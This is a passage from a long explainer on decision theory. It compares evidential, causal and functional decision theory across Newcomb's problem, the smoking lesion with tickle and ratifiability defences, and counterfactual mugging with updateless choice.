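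Chappell answers that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. She wishes she had that disposition, so that the predictor would have put the million in, and she would then like to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. The game with 1,000 players partly supports him, because the richest players are the 50 who had a one-boxing character but took both boxes. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody can plan to be one of them, since a good enough predictor would foresee the plan. But that shows only that Rachel cannot have everything she wants, not that she envies Irene's choice.

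*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, tests how far people trust this kind of argument by presenting one problem in two ways. Professor Causey's building has electrical outlets that scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it gives her a shock if she does and a slightly worse one if she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't touch it, it never gives a shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if she touches it after all, though nobody has ever heard the melody. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicts, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Children, cats and first-year students mostly leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

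In the next scene, Professor Evidentia wants to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week, a reliable device predicted whether she would fire. If it predicted that she would not, it gave the visitor twenty shocks then. Visitors therefore almost always suffer one shock in total if their hosts fire and twenty if they don't. When the visitor tries to tell Evidentia what happened last week, she puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew, she would no longer want to fire.

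The results support firing the stun gun as much as they support keeping away from the outlets. Most people will find them convincing in the corridor but irrelevant in the office. Elga thinks the two situations differ only in "window dressing", and that our intuitions must be wrong about at least one of them. He does not say which, but anyone who finds Causey ridiculous because he keeps getting hurt should be prepared to defend Evidentia.

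### When a good disposition leads to a bad act

The argument that an act is rational because the best program would choose it assumes that if it is best to be disposed to do something, then doing it is rational. Chappell names the philosopher David Gauthier as the academic defender of this view and Derek Parfit as its critic.

Chappell offers a counterexample in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. People would be better off being irrational, but that would not make their irrational acts reasonable. Commenters replied that the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas FDT and similar theories are meant for cases in which only what people do, or would do, affects the outcome.

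This reply fails against another of Chappell's cases, adapted from Parfit. Everyone can see that Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Everyone can see this too, and Tom leaves him alone. One day, through a mental glitch, Tom threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

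Taking the pill was sensible because it protected Joe from a man who responds only to what Joe would do. But when Tom is standing there with the bomb, it is very hard to believe that refusing to shine his shoes is rational.

Followers of FDT accept this kind of result if mistakes are rare enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who always pays loses $1,000 each time. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse, someone who always refuses loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses even after she receives the blackmail letter, when refusing will cost her $1,000,000 and paying would cost $1,000. If the error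 rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, which Burgess compared with Newcomb's problem, is more favorable to Gauthier's view. A billionaire offers to pay a player if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon she has nothing left to gain by drinking. She can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them.

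If she thinks it is rational to act on the best disposition, she has no such difficulty. She forms the intention, has the million dollars by morning, then drinks the toxin and is ill for a day. A causal decision theorist would take a pill tonight that made her drink the toxin tomorrow, but she would still say that drinking it did her no good.

The drinker is better off than if she had never had her disposition, even after she acts on it. Joe is not better off for having his once Tom has made his mistake. One could therefore accept Gauthier's step only for people whose disposition has already benefited them by the time they act on it. This restriction does not settle what Newcomb's player should do, because she cannot tell whether being a one-boxer has benefited her. If the million is there, it has, as the drinker's disposition did. If the predictor wrongly expected her to take both boxes,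 she gets nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Followers of FDT also argue, without appealing to who ends up rich, that a causal decision theorist who can rewrite her decision procedure has a reason to stop using CDT. Suppose that on Monday she knows of two predictors, one who scanned her on Sunday and one who will scan her on Tuesday. Under CDT, she should install a procedure that takes both boxes from Sunday's predictor and one box from Tuesday's. Yudkowsky and Soares give such a theory credit for revealing its own flaws but consider it a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They add that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had.

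They report that Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational person can be inconsistent over time in this way. A causal decision theorist can defend this by separating the effects of having a theory from the truth of its claims about acts. Parfit used an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make the raving that follows rational. Likewise, binding yourself on Monday changes what the predictor will do, but acting on Wednesday as though you had bound yourself does not change what is in the box.

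FDT does not always recommend itself either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives a million dollars to people who follow EDT. An FDT follower who heard about this in time would have good reason to switch to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the mind reader rewards people for how they decide rather than for what they do. But then a theory is only required to recommend itself in fair games, and a causal decision theorist can ask why failing in fair games shows that a theory is false when failing in unfair ones does not.

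The complaint matters to an engineer whether or not CDT is true. If she builds a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code, she should not expect it to keep following CDT, so she may prefer to choose the decision procedure it ends up with herself.

### When the player may be the prediction

In one version of the game, Monday's question and Wednesday's have the same answer for everyone. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If a simulated mind can be conscious, the simulation will also think it is standing in front of two boxes, so the player cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

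Suppose there is one simulation, she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and she wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If she is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This is a causal calculation, and Neal concludes that CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box here. FDT does too, because the simulation runs the player's own decision function. Anyone who imagines this kind of predictor can take one box without giving up CDT.

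Neal thinks that present-day technology could use statistical patterns to build a less accurate predictor that is still good enough for EDT to recommend one box. He thinks the player facing such a predictor should take both boxes, because she knows that she is not a simulation, and nothing she does can change the contents.

The player and her critics can agree about which program she should have submitted on Monday. They disagree about whether that gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind on Wednesday. It does if an act is rational whenever the best procedure to install would produce it. Gauthier and the functional decision theorists accept some form of that principle, and Lewis and Joyce reject it. An engineer can use a fuller description of the predictor to work out what to build, but the player can't use it to settle whether the principle is true. The engineering approach answers a different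 question, and its answer is enough only for someone who doesn't also have to choose whether to take one box or both.

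## The smoking lesion and the source of the correlation

Much of the argument about Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. The smoking lesion problem produces the same conflict between EDT and CDT without a predictor. Some people have a lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue, that causes cancer and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking itself does no harm. A woman who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

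The smoking lesion story began in the 1950s, when the high cancer rate among smokers became common knowledge and tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take the idea seriously. The companies assumed that anyone who believed it would keep smoking, but *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that EDT seems to tell believers to quit anyway. Because smoking does cause cancer in the real world, the online explainer *Smoking Lesion* calls the usual wording of the problem "needlessly confusing".

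Suppose half of people have the lesion, and 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else smoke. Cancer strikes 50% of carriers and 1% of the others, whether or not they smoke. Out of 1,000 people, 400 carriers and 100 non-carriers smoke, so 80% of smokers have the lesion. Only 20% of non-smokers have it. The cancer rates are therefore:

Smokers: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1% = 40.2%

Non-smokers: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%

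Let smoking be worth 1 to the woman, and let cancer cost her 100. If she takes these rates as her own chances, EDT gives:

EV(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.402 = −39.2

EV(abstain) = −100 × 0.108 = −10.8

So a simple follower of EDT abstains. A causal decision theorist says that the woman either has the lesion or doesn't, and that her cancer risk is the same whether or not she smokes. If she thinks there is a 50% chance she has it, that risk is 25.5%, so smoking is worth −24.5 and abstaining −25.5. Smoking is better by 1 however likely she thinks the lesion is.

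David Lewis called this sort of abstaining an "irrational policy of managing the news". The engineering answer agrees with his here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, because teaching people EDT would not change who has the lesion. If all the pupils abstained, as simple EDT recommends, 25.5% of them would still get cancer, and all of them would have given up smoking without lowering their risk.

### A craving she can notice

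The usual story does not say how the lesion causes people to smoke. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* supposes that it makes them enjoy smoking, and its author doubts that the case then counts against EDT. A woman who feels a craving has evidence about the lesion before she lights a cigarette. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is the craving.

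Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel a craving. Seven in eight people who feel it smoke, and so does one in eight of those who don't. The lesion affects smoking in no other way. Among 1,600 people, half of them carriers, the numbers are:

| | Smokers | Carriers among smokers | Non-smokers | Carriers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel a craving | 700 | 630 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
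| Feel no craving | 100 | 10 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

The bottom row has the same percentages as before, but within each of the other rows smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to be carriers. If the woman feels a craving, her cancer risk is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 1% = 45.1%, whether or not she smokes. EDT now gives:

EV(smoke | craving) = 1 − 45.1 = −44.1

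EV(abstain | craving) = −45.1

If she feels no craving, her risk is 5.9% either way. If smoking is still worth 1 to her, smoking has a value of −4.9 and abstaining −5.9. So she smokes in both cases, as CDT recommends. EDT requires her to use all her evidence, and her mistake was to apply the figures for everyone when she knew which row she was in.

The defence works only if smoking gives almost no further evidence of being a carrier once the craving is known. If, among people with the same craving, smokers were more likely than non-smokers to be carriers by more than about two percentage points, EDT would recommend that she abstain. People often know their own desires only vaguely, so a remaining correlation of that size is easy to imagine. The researcher Benya Fallenstein thinks the problem is a poor argument against EDT for AI systems in particular, because such a system would know what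 it values and could take that into account.

### Watching oneself decide

Suppose instead that carriers feel nothing unusual, but the lesion influences their deliberation so that they more often decide to smoke. Eells thought a rational agent could deal with this too, by observing her own reasoning and noticing which act she is leaning towards. This leaning is a "metatickle". *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes how the agent calculates the value of each act, leans towards one, treats the leaning as evidence, and calculates again until nothing changes.

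Suppose her leaning is as good evidence of the lesion as her act would be. At first she leans towards abstaining, so she puts her cancer risk at 10.8%. Once she has taken this leaning into account, her act would give her no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is worth −9.8 and abstaining −10.8, so she starts to lean towards smoking. This new leaning raises her estimated risk to 40.2%, and abstaining would not lower it. Smoking is now worth −39.2 and abstaining −40.2, so she stops deliberating and smokes.

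She may be inferring too much from her inclination to smoke. If all careful followers of EDT go through the same steps, whether or not they have the lesion, then her inclination is no evidence about whether she has it. Her risk is then 25.5%, and she should still smoke.

Jeffrey built a similar check into the rule for choosing. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you finally decide on it, no other act has a higher expected value. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." On the figures above, smoking is ratifiable and abstaining is not. Eells defended EDT as it stood, claiming that people who apply it carefully get the right answer. Jeffrey's revised rule could also guide people who don't monitor their own reasoning, which Sobel suggests may have been part of its appeal.

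### Slips after the decision

Both repairs assume that once the agent knows what she has decided, acting on that decision gives her no further evidence. Bas van Fraassen pointed out to Jeffrey that this assumption can fail if the hidden cause has its effect after the decision. His example was a prisoner's dilemma, but a lesion could work in the same way.

Suppose the lesion has no effect on what people decide, but one in ten carriers who decide not to smoke absent-mindedly light up anyway, and one in ten non-carriers who decide to smoke never get round to it. Everyone else does what they decided. Of 100 people who decide to smoke, 50 are carriers, who all smoke, and 50 are non-carriers, of whom 45 smoke. In this group, the cancer risk is 26.8% for those who smoke and 1% for those who don't. If the woman has decided to smoke, smoking is therefore worth −25.8 and not smoking is worth −1, so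 smoking is not ratifiable. Of 100 people who decide against smoking, the five who smoke anyway are all carriers. Their risk is 50%, against 24.2% for the other 95, so abstaining is ratifiable. Jeffrey had hoped his rule would give the causal answer in such cases, but van Fraassen's example persuaded him that it would not always do so.

Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent has no use for a theory of rational choice if something will enforce the correlation whatever she decides. They added that the worse EDT does in such a case, the less appropriate it is to apply any such theory. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answered that slips in carrying out a decision can be correlated with the state without making the outcome inevitable. In the example, nine in ten carriers who decide not to smoke succeed, so the decision is plainly worth making.

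An evidential decision theorist has a better reply, which is to evaluate the woman's decision, since that is what she controls. Deciding to smoke is not evidence of the lesion in this version, so her risk is 25.5% either way. She has a 95% chance of smoking if she decides to and a 5% chance if she decides not to. Deciding to smoke is worth 0.95 − 25.5 = −24.55, and deciding not to is worth 0.05 − 25.5 = −25.45. CDT gives the same figures. The conflict came from counting the slip as part of her choice.

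### Two further objections to the repairs

Ratifiability sometimes rules out every act. In the problem Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in the city he predicted the man would choose. Whichever city the man decides on, the other looks safer. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are sceptical of ratifiability mainly because of cases like this.

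Even when exactly one act is ratifiable, choosing it may look wrong. Armendt discusses a case from Eells and William Harper in which an accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C. If the forecast was C, acts A, B and C pay 5, 2 and 4; otherwise they pay 1, 3 and 2. Only B is ratifiable, but a causal decision theorist who is 60% confident that the forecast was C expects 3.4 from A and only 2.4 from B. Eells and Harper would have her choose B, but Armendt would have her choose A, because he thinks being happy with a choice after making it is pleasant but isn't what makes it correct.

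Sobel's objection also applies to metatickles. Smoking is better by 1 whether or not the woman has the lesion, so EDT and CDT must agree once her act stops being evidence about the lesion. When neither act is better in every state, removing the correlation may not be enough to make them agree. For example, a cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the screen flashes the word "popcorn", too briefly to notice, if and only if there is some left. She also believes that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

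Suppose popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10 and staying put 0. If the chance of popcorn is 1% overall but 99% given that she goes, CDT values going at −9.8 and EDT values it at 9.8. Watching herself deliberate makes matters worse, because the more she leans towards going, the surer she becomes that there is popcorn, until she is nearly certain of it whether she goes or not. Her act is then no longer evidence, but her belief is wrong and EDT still recommends going to the lobby. Going is also ratifiable, while staying is not, because if she decided to stay and then went anyway, that would suggest the signal had worked. Sobel thinks that staying is the only sensible course.

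This example is weak because going is a sign of popcorn only if the signal causes it. If she goes because of a calculation she would have made anyway, her going is not evidence about the vendor. An evidential decision theorist who realised this would stay in her seat. Sobel's story requires her to believe that only the signal is likely to make her go, even though she follows a theory that would make her go without it.

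### Could anyone come to believe it?

The researcher Abram Demski thinks a test case should be one that an agent could come to believe she is in, ideally by learning from experience, because putting her into a problem "from nothing" tells us little about how she should reason. He doubts that the usual smoking lesion qualifies, because it assumes that carriers are more likely to smoke, while followers of EDT who face the problem do not smoke.

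Imagine a population in which everyone follows EDT and starts out believing the original figures. Nobody chooses to smoke, so it is no longer true that 80% of carriers do. People can learn what smoking indicates only if somebody smokes, so suppose that 1% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers smoke by accident. The cancer rate among these smokers is 25.5%, the same as among everyone else. Once people notice this, EDT recommends smoking. If everyone then smokes except for a few random people who abstain by accident, the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers are still equal. Experience has removed the correlation, so EDT and CDT no longer disagree.

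The correlation would survive if carriers had accidents more often, as in the example with slips. Demski concedes that a lesion that acts after the decision, like a trembling hand, may need different treatment. But people who recorded their decisions as well as their acts would find that deciding to smoke did not predict cancer.

Demski also tried to construct a version of the smoking lesion that a follower of EDT could actually face. Some robots like smoking and others don't, and the ones that like it are at risk of destruction. No robot can inspect its own preferences, so its choice is its only evidence of whether it likes smoking. A robot that likes smoking may then abstain under EDT because smoking would be evidence that it is at risk, whereas under CDT it would smoke. One critic replied that the robot's calculation is inconsistent, since it treats its preferences as unknown when it estimates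 the danger but uses them to calculate the value of smoking.

Another reply is that a stipulated belief is enough to test a theory. EDT and CDT take probabilities as inputs, and neither formula depends on where they came from. A woman could read a survey of people who have never heard of decision theory and conclude that her own smoking would be as strong a sign of the lesion as theirs. If EDT then gives her bad advice, that counts against EDT even if she should not have drawn that conclusion.

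Demski's demand has more force against the engineering question, because a built agent must get its probabilities from somewhere, though he also applies it to one-off encounters with a predictor. The demand also shows that a woman who knows that she follows EDT and what it recommends should not simply borrow the survey's figures. But someone who is unsure how she will decide could coherently accept them. An act can be rational given mistaken beliefs, so the act question still needs an answer for her.

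### Correlations that survive

EDT and CDT conflict in the lesion story only if we rule out each of these escapes. The lesion must influence the decision itself, without any craving or leaning that the woman can detect, and she must believe that her own decision is as informative as anyone else's. Her cancer risk is then 40.2% given that she decides to smoke and 10.8% given that she decides not to, and she has no further relevant evidence. From the same facts, EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Eells would say that a fully rational agent is never so ignorant of her own mind. But the woman is one of the "less sophisticated agents" who, he also wrote, should be able to use a decision theory.

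In *Decision*, Jeffrey doubts that the smoker has a choice, just as he doubts that Newcomb's player has one. In his version of Fisher's story, smokers with the bad gene have a 90% chance of continuing and the others have a 50% chance, so he thinks that neither quitting nor continuing is an option for them. But the 90% may only mean that few smokers with the gene decide to quit.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no lesion and no hidden influence on the mind. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he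 sees red. He now sees a red light.

If his policy is not to pay, he will see an average of 1.8 red lights when the coin lands tails and 0.2 when it lands heads, so his credence in torture is 1.8/2 = 90%. If his policy is to pay, the averages are 1.89 and 0.29, and his credence is 1.89/2.18, or about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should pay if he dreads torture enough for the difference to outweigh a dollar. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured as often as people who don't. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his money.

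These figures count red lights the way the absent-minded driver counted exits. Isaacs and Levinstein show that halfers reach the same figures if one light is bright and the other dim, in random order. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidence comes from what John does in the other round, not from a feeling he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability rule would probably stop him from paying, but then he would no longer be following classic EDT. The correlation would remain even if everyone followed EDT, since it depends only on how the light works and on John's certainty that he will choose the same way twice. Even though John knows where the correlation comes from, EDT and CDT still disagree about whether he should pay.

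## Counterfactual mugging

EDT and CDT disagree about John's red light, but they give the same answer in counterfactual mugging. Critics of that answer think both theories go wrong by letting an agent act on what she has just learned.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a predictor named Omega, which never lies. Omega tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She knew nothing about the game until after the toss, she will never see Omega again, and nothing that happens to her later depends on her answer.

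| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| She would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who will pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. But the woman knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Under CDT, she should refuse because paying only causes her to lose $100. She should also refuse under EDT. Paying would be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded her after heads, but she knows that the coin landed tails, so this evidence doesn't raise her expected payoff.

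The argument from wealth helps payers less here than it helped one-boxers. Suppose Omega plays with 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and half of each group get tails. The payers gain $4,950 on average and the refusers gain nothing. But among the 1,000 people whom Omega asks for money, every refuser ends up $100 better off than every payer.

One commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. The seller calls while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for the $100. Many people would pay him. But other commenters pointed out that Bob is a friend whose future favours matter, and that the story leaves out the condition that he would have given you the winnings only if you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Without the friendship, the intuition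 that you should pay is much weaker.

### Choosing without updating

People who think the woman should pay usually defend updateless choice, the method that Dai recommended to the absent-minded driver. Write V for the money she gets. An agent who updates asks

which act *a* has the highest E(V | tails, a)?

An updateless agent asks

which policy π has the highest E(V | π)?

and uses her probabilities from before the toss. Then she does whatever that policy assigns to tails. She doesn't doubt that the coin landed tails. She uses the fact to look up which part of her policy applies, but she does not use it to remove heads from the calculation.

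This involves two changes, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent needs both to act as she would have bound herself to act. If the woman compares whole policies but gives heads a probability of zero, paying still loses her $100. If she leaves heads at ½ but considers changing only her act, with Omega's prediction fixed, paying costs her ½ × $100 = $50 on average and gains nothing. Paying has the higher expected value only if she keeps heads at ½ and also lets the prediction vary with her policy. The same paper analyses FDT as updateless choice combined with a different notion of causation, so Fiona, the FDT follower who refused to pay the blackmailer, pays Omega.

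*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with an equivalent card game, devised by Scott Garrabrant, that two people could play. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, *p*, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is very good at predicting how she plays. If she never shows her card, *p* is always ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and an average of 50 cents per game. Her best policy is therefore to hide every card, even though showing a low card once she holds it would save her 25 cents.

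### Paying not to know

Suppose that before the toss, the woman in Nesov's example could either give Omega a binding answer or wait to hear how the coin landed. If she follows CDT or EDT and waits, she will refuse to pay on tails. Omega will foresee this, so she will get nothing on heads. If she answers before the toss, she will promise to pay, which has an expected value of $4,950. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $4,950 to avoid learning how the coin landed before she answers.

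This seems to contradict a theorem. Savage and the statistician I. J. Good each proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and Janina Hosiasson had published the central result in 1931. Ahmed and Salow illustrate it in *Don't Look Now* with a bet that wins or loses a dollar on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the horse has an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing. A tipster offers a free tip, and he is as likely to forecast a win as a loss. The horse's chance is 80% if he forecasts a win and 20% if he forecasts a loss. Someone who listens bets only after a favourable tip, which makes listening worth ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30.

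In general, if *e* stands for what the agent might learn, the theorem says

Σ P(e) × max EV(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EV(a | e)

where "max" means the value for the best act. On the left, she picks the best act for each thing she might learn. On the right, she picks a single act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because she could always learn *e* and then do what she would have done anyway. Ahmed and Salow compare this with a government that sets taxes. If it chooses the best tax regime for each state separately, national income will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

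The comparison assumes that the regime in Alaska has no effect on incomes in Alabama. The mugging violates the corresponding assumption, because what the woman gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails, so the theorem, though true, doesn't apply to this game. Refusing saves her $100 after tails but costs her $10,000 after heads. If Omega paid a fixed amount *x* on heads, regardless of what she would do on tails, a promise to pay would be worth ½x − $50 and a promise to refuse ½x. She would then lose nothing by waiting to see how the coin landed before deciding.

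*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to people who remain uncertain about what they have learned, so her having only Omega's word for the toss does not explain the exception either.

Schwarz gives other exceptions in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. If you plan to read a crime novel for the suspense, you have good reason not to learn who the villain is. In another case, a reliable predictor put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and otherwise put $2 in a white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident that the predictor expected it, and you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your present estimate. Under CDT, you therefore should not look, even if you would only see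 the weather.

So willingness to pay to avoid information does not by itself show that a theory is wrong. The theorem doesn't support refusing either, because it doesn't cover games in which a payoff depends on what the agent would do in another situation.

### What the story leaves out

In *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, Campolo argues that it may be impossible to identify the correct solution to the mugging without more detail. The calculation that favours paying starts before the coin toss, and Campolo asks why it should start there and what that starting point represents.

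If the woman maximizes value from the moment she answers Omega, she refuses. She could instead start from her first conscious moment or, if she is an AI, from the moment of her creation. She would then pay if the coin landed after that moment. She might not pay if her makers had already seen it land tails, because they would have had no reason to build an agent that hands over $100. Campolo even considers starting from the beginning of space-time, since the universe we observe may be one outcome of a random process. She would then pay even if the coin was tossed before she was born.

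The starting point also determines which other games she has to consider. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let *n* be the probability that she meets No-mega rather than Omega. Before she meets either, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − n) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000n, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 33%. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she meets Omega, but an updateless agent may have to consider every predictor she might have met. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations.

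Campolo next asks what counts as the decision. If the woman decides by choosing a policy, it is unclear when she may change it and why changing it is not just another act. It is also unclear why there should be exactly two levels, acts and policies. A program that selects policies uses some code to do so, and one could ask why the agent doesn't select that code as well.

Finally, Campolo wants to know how the predictor works, because a prediction based on facial expressions, for example, might fail against someone with a good poker face.

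Campolo lists details of different kinds. Omega's method and how likely the woman was to meet No-mega are facts about the game, and Nesov could have added them to the story. But the moment from which she ought to maximize value is not a fact about Omega, the coin or the woman. If Nesov had written "and she should maximize from before the toss", he would have told the reader the answer.

A 2026 online essay helps sort these details by separating three questions that a decision theory has to answer. How good is a gamble, given its possible results and their probabilities? What should an agent suppose to be different when she considers an option? How should the choices she makes before and after learning something fit together? The dispute over the mugging is mainly about the third question, while the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the second.

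The answer to the first can also change what an updateless agent does. Suppose Omega offers only $250 on heads. Someone who maximizes expected money would pay, since ½ × $250 − ½ × $100 = $75. Someone who starts with $1,000 and values money by its logarithm would also pay, because any prize above about $111 is enough for her. But the philosopher Lara Buchak allows a rational agent to give less weight to gains that are merely possible. If the agent starts from the worst result and weights the possible improvement by the square of its probability, the paying policy is worth −$100 + ¼ × $350 = −$12.50, so the agent refuses. With the original $10,000, all three would pay if they evaluated the policy from before the toss, so a different attitude to risk does not explain the original disagreement.

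### If she may be a simulation

The conflict disappears if, after heads, Omega finds out what the woman would do on tails by simulating her in full detail. The simulated woman has the same thoughts and hears the same request. A woman who hears that the coin landed tails may then, like Neal's Newcomb player, be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated.

Suppose Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails. She is then equally likely to be the real woman after tails or the simulated woman after heads. If she is real, paying costs $100. If she is simulated, paying causes Omega to give the real woman $10,000. The expected gain from paying is

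½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

This is the same figure as before the toss, but she now reaches it by an ordinary causal calculation after hearing Omega's announcement. If Omega also runs a simulation after tails, she has three equally likely positions. Paying makes no difference in the third, so the gain falls to ⅓ × $10,000 − ⅓ × $100 = $3,300. If Omega runs a simulation only after heads, she should pay if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than about 1%.

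Like Neal's argument, this calculation assumes that the simulation is conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation, and that the woman cares about the real woman's money even if she is the simulation. But here Omega must also falsely tell the simulated woman that the coin landed tails, which contradicts Nesov's stipulation that Omega is completely honest.

The causal calculation can also differ from updateless choice. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers $100 on heads, and runs two simulations after heads. Judged from before the toss, paying loses 50 cents on average, so the updateless choice is to refuse. But if the woman considers the three positions equally likely, she thinks she is probably a simulation. If she also assumes that the other simulation pays, she values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, so she pays. She is counting one prize twice, as the absent-minded driver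 counted one trip once for each exit.

### A version with nothing missing

To see whether the disagreement remains, suppose Omega studied the woman's way of deciding last week, as a programmer might read a short program and see what it will print without running it. No simulated woman ever existed. Omega is right about 90% of the people who would pay and 90% of those who would refuse. The woman has reliable reports about all this from earlier players. She never had reason to expect a predictor who rewards refusers, nobody will find out what she does, and she wants only as much money as possible.

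| | Value before the toss | Value once she knows it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,450 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $500 | $0 |

The first column accounts for Omega's prediction errors. If the coin lands heads, someone who would pay gets $10,000 in 90% of cases, and someone who would refuse gets it in 10%.

Followers of every theory accept all four figures, but those of CDT and EDT use the second column and refuse to pay. Updateless agents use the first column and pay, as they would with any predictor that is right more than 50.5% of the time. Neither side needs another fact about the coin, Omega or the woman, so specifying the problem has not dissolved the paradox.

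People who pay the $100 may value something that refusers ignore, namely the $10,000 they would have received on heads. Such values need not be incoherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that someone can rank combinations of actual and merely possible outcomes and still satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. But the woman in this version cares only about money she actually gets, so if she should pay, it must be for a different reason.

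### Reasons to pay and reasons to refuse

Everyone agrees that she should have bound herself to pay if she had heard about the game in time. Nesov suggests a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused Omega the $100. One commenter on his post argues from this that she should pay even without a contract. If the coin had landed heads and Omega told you it was withholding $10,000 because it predicted you would refuse to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. If you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, the commenter says, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X".

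But the woman made no contract, and the coin has already landed. A player in Newcomb's problem who acts as though she had bound herself usually finds a million dollars in the box, whereas the woman who does so just loses $100. The commenter's argument also relies on Gauthier's step from a good disposition to a rational act. One way to make that step more plausible, discussed earlier, is to restrict it to people whose disposition has already benefited them. The woman knows that hers has not, so on the restricted principle she has no reason to pay.

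Another argument is that a programmer who expects her AI system to meet Omega should build one that pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) presents choosing by policy as essentially what CDT would prescribe in advance, so even a causal decision theorist would build this system. This settles what to build before the coin is tossed, though a programmer who already knows that it landed tails would not build a system that pays. The argument also doesn't show that the system has a reason to pay after tails, beyond the fact that its programmer made it that way.

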